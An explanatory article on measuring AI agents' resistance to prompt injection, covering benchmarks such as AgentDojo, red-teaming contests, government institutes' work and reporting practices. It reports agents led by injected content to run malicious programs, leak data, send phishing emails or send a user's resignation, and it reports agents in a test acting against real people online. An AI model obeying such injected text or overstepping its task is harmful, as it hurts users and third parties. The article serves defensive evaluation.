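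Repairing an old benchmark often takes less work than building a new one. CAISI says its staff spent several days on AgentDojo, fixing bugs and adding injected tasks in which the agent runs a malicious program, leaks large amounts of data or sends personalised phishing emails. The agent often carried out all three kinds of task. CAISI published its improvements, but this created another version of AgentDojo.

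A new benchmark is easier to justify if it tests something new and its results can be compared with older ones. MultiAgentDojo, for example, reuses AgentDojo's tasks, and its designers checked that splitting up the tools hadn't changed the difficulty. The five models completed an average of 71.7% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 71.0% on the original.

Training a model on attacks is legitimate, since the aim is for it to resist them. Its test score is misleading only if the test uses the same attacks or close variants of them. Testers can prevent this by keeping a separate set of attacks for testing and replacing it regularly, which is a reason to maintain a few benchmarks well rather than create many and abandon them.

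### Does publishing attacks help attackers?

Published attack texts can save an attacker work, and companies can't repair a model as quickly as they can patch ordinary software. Gray Swan reduces this risk by keeping most of its contestants' attacks private.

But secrecy can also hurt defenders, because developers who don't know what current attacks look like will prepare for old ones. OpenAI apparently accepts this argument in some cases. In March 2026 it published part of an attack that outside researchers had reported to it and that had worked in half of the tests.

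The balance depends on the attack. Publishing an attack that works on only one product probably does little harm once the developer has fixed the weakness. An attack that works on many models, as some in the Arena did, is more dangerous to publish because all of those models' developers would have to respond.

### When red teaming becomes reassurance

A company can say it has "red-teamed" a product after a month of expert attacks or an afternoon with volunteers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), an early warning about this vagueness, examined six exercises from the first years of modern chatbots, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. It found no agreement on what red teaming should cover or what counted as success.

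Many of the exercises had only a broad goal, such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Given such a goal, testers with limited time sometimes kept returning to whatever was easiest to break, and harder risks could go untested. Only half of the exercises led to the publication of specific examples of harmful behaviour. Feffer and colleagues thought red teaming useful, but wrote that treating it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

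One proposal is a list of questions for organisers of red-teaming exercises. Before the exercise, organisers should specify the product version, its safeguards, the threat and the acceptable level of risk. During it, they should record who takes part and whether the participants' resources resemble a real attacker's. Afterwards, they should report what the exercise cost, what they are withholding and why, and how they will check that the repairs work.

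Organisers of prompt injection contests now answer many of these questions. The Arena's organisers, for example, described the scenarios, the rule for success, the number of attempts and the safeguards they had asked companies to turn off. The acceptable level of risk is harder to specify, because it depends on what a company will use the model for.

Criticism has also broadened since 2024. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most exercises still look only for technical weaknesses in models, or in systems built directly around them, although red teaming began as a way to question whole plans. A red team with that wider task could ask whether an email summariser needs permission to send mail at all.

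### Government work

In January 2026, CAISI asked the public for advice on securing agents and measuring their security, and said that the answers may inform its evaluations and technical guidelines (Federal Register, 2026). CAISI also helped analyse the Arena's results and plans to use the contest's data to improve its own measurements.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. In July 2025 it took part in an international exercise that tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. In October 2026 it set out its view of the technical practices that leading AI developers most urgently need. It has also released free software that helps testers follow an agent's work and decide when they have run enough tests. But none of the titles or summaries of its 2026 blog posts mentions prompt injection.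 Most of the posts about agents concern what models can do, or how they behave when no one is attacking them.

Cybersecurity agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US also published joint advice for organisations that use agents, on 1 May according to NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). The agencies strongly recommend restricting agents' access to sensitive data and critical systems, according to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers. A passage quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* tells organisations to assume, until evaluation methods and standards mature, that agents may behave unexpectedly. The agencies are therefore recommending limits before better tests are available.

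### Comparing the proposed practices

The practices that researchers and officials propose address different failures, so none of them can replace all the others.

| Practice | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintained benchmarks | Scoring errors, old attacks and unnoticed regressions | Staff time and rerunning older models | Universities or government institutes |
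| Recurring contests | Kinds of attack that nobody has thought of | Prizes and scarce skilled attackers | Specialist companies with several sponsors |
| Whole-product tests | Weaknesses outside the model | Safe test environments and repetition after updates | Developers and large customers |
| Independent access | Developers choosing which results to publish | Confidentiality agreements and secure facilities | Government institutes and vetted researchers |
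| Standard reporting | Results that readers can't compare | Extra record-keeping and less flattering headlines | Developers, under pressure from customers or regulators |

Maintaining a benchmark costs little, but often no one is responsible for it. According to Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), AgentDojo's latest official release was in October 2025, while several general testing tools had new releases within the past few weeks. Academic researchers usually get more credit for creating a new benchmark than for maintaining an old one, so a government institute may be better placed to do this work.

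Contests are expensive by comparison, with prize funds of $40,000 to $300,000 in the Gray Swan contests described earlier. They are a poor way to check every update because the contestants and attacks change from one contest to the next. It makes more sense to hold them a few times a year and add the best new attacks to a private benchmark.

A developer can run simple tests of the whole product before every release. Ten of the 16 tools in the Agent Security Index comparison are free and open-source. Only one of the six commercial tools has public prices, with plans at $149 and $1,499 a month. These tools are good at catching known weaknesses but can't replace a skilled attacker who studies the product.

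Testing realistic agents can also endanger outsiders. In July 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, with 19 such actions across 10 of 122 runs. The test wasn't about prompt injection, but anyone who gives an agent real accounts and internet access for an injection test needs to guard against the same behaviour.

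Independent testers need more than an ordinary customer account. OpenAI's automated attacker for its Atlas browser agent can read the private reasoning of the model it is attacking, try an attack in a simulator and revise it before the final attempt. It once found an email that caused an agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI doesn't show this reasoning to outsiders, so they test with less information. There are also fewer independent tools than the total suggests, because Promptfoo, the open-source tool with the most GitHub stars in the comparison, now belongs to OpenAI.

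Standard reporting would cost the least money. A useful report would include the product version, the active safeguards, what the attacker knew, and the numbers of scenarios and attempts. It would also include success rates per attempt and per scenario, the share of ordinary tasks completed, and the judge's error rates. Companies already have most of this information after a serious test. But a company that publishes all of it can look worse than a rival that publishes one good number, so few will publish it unless large customers or regulators require it of everyone.
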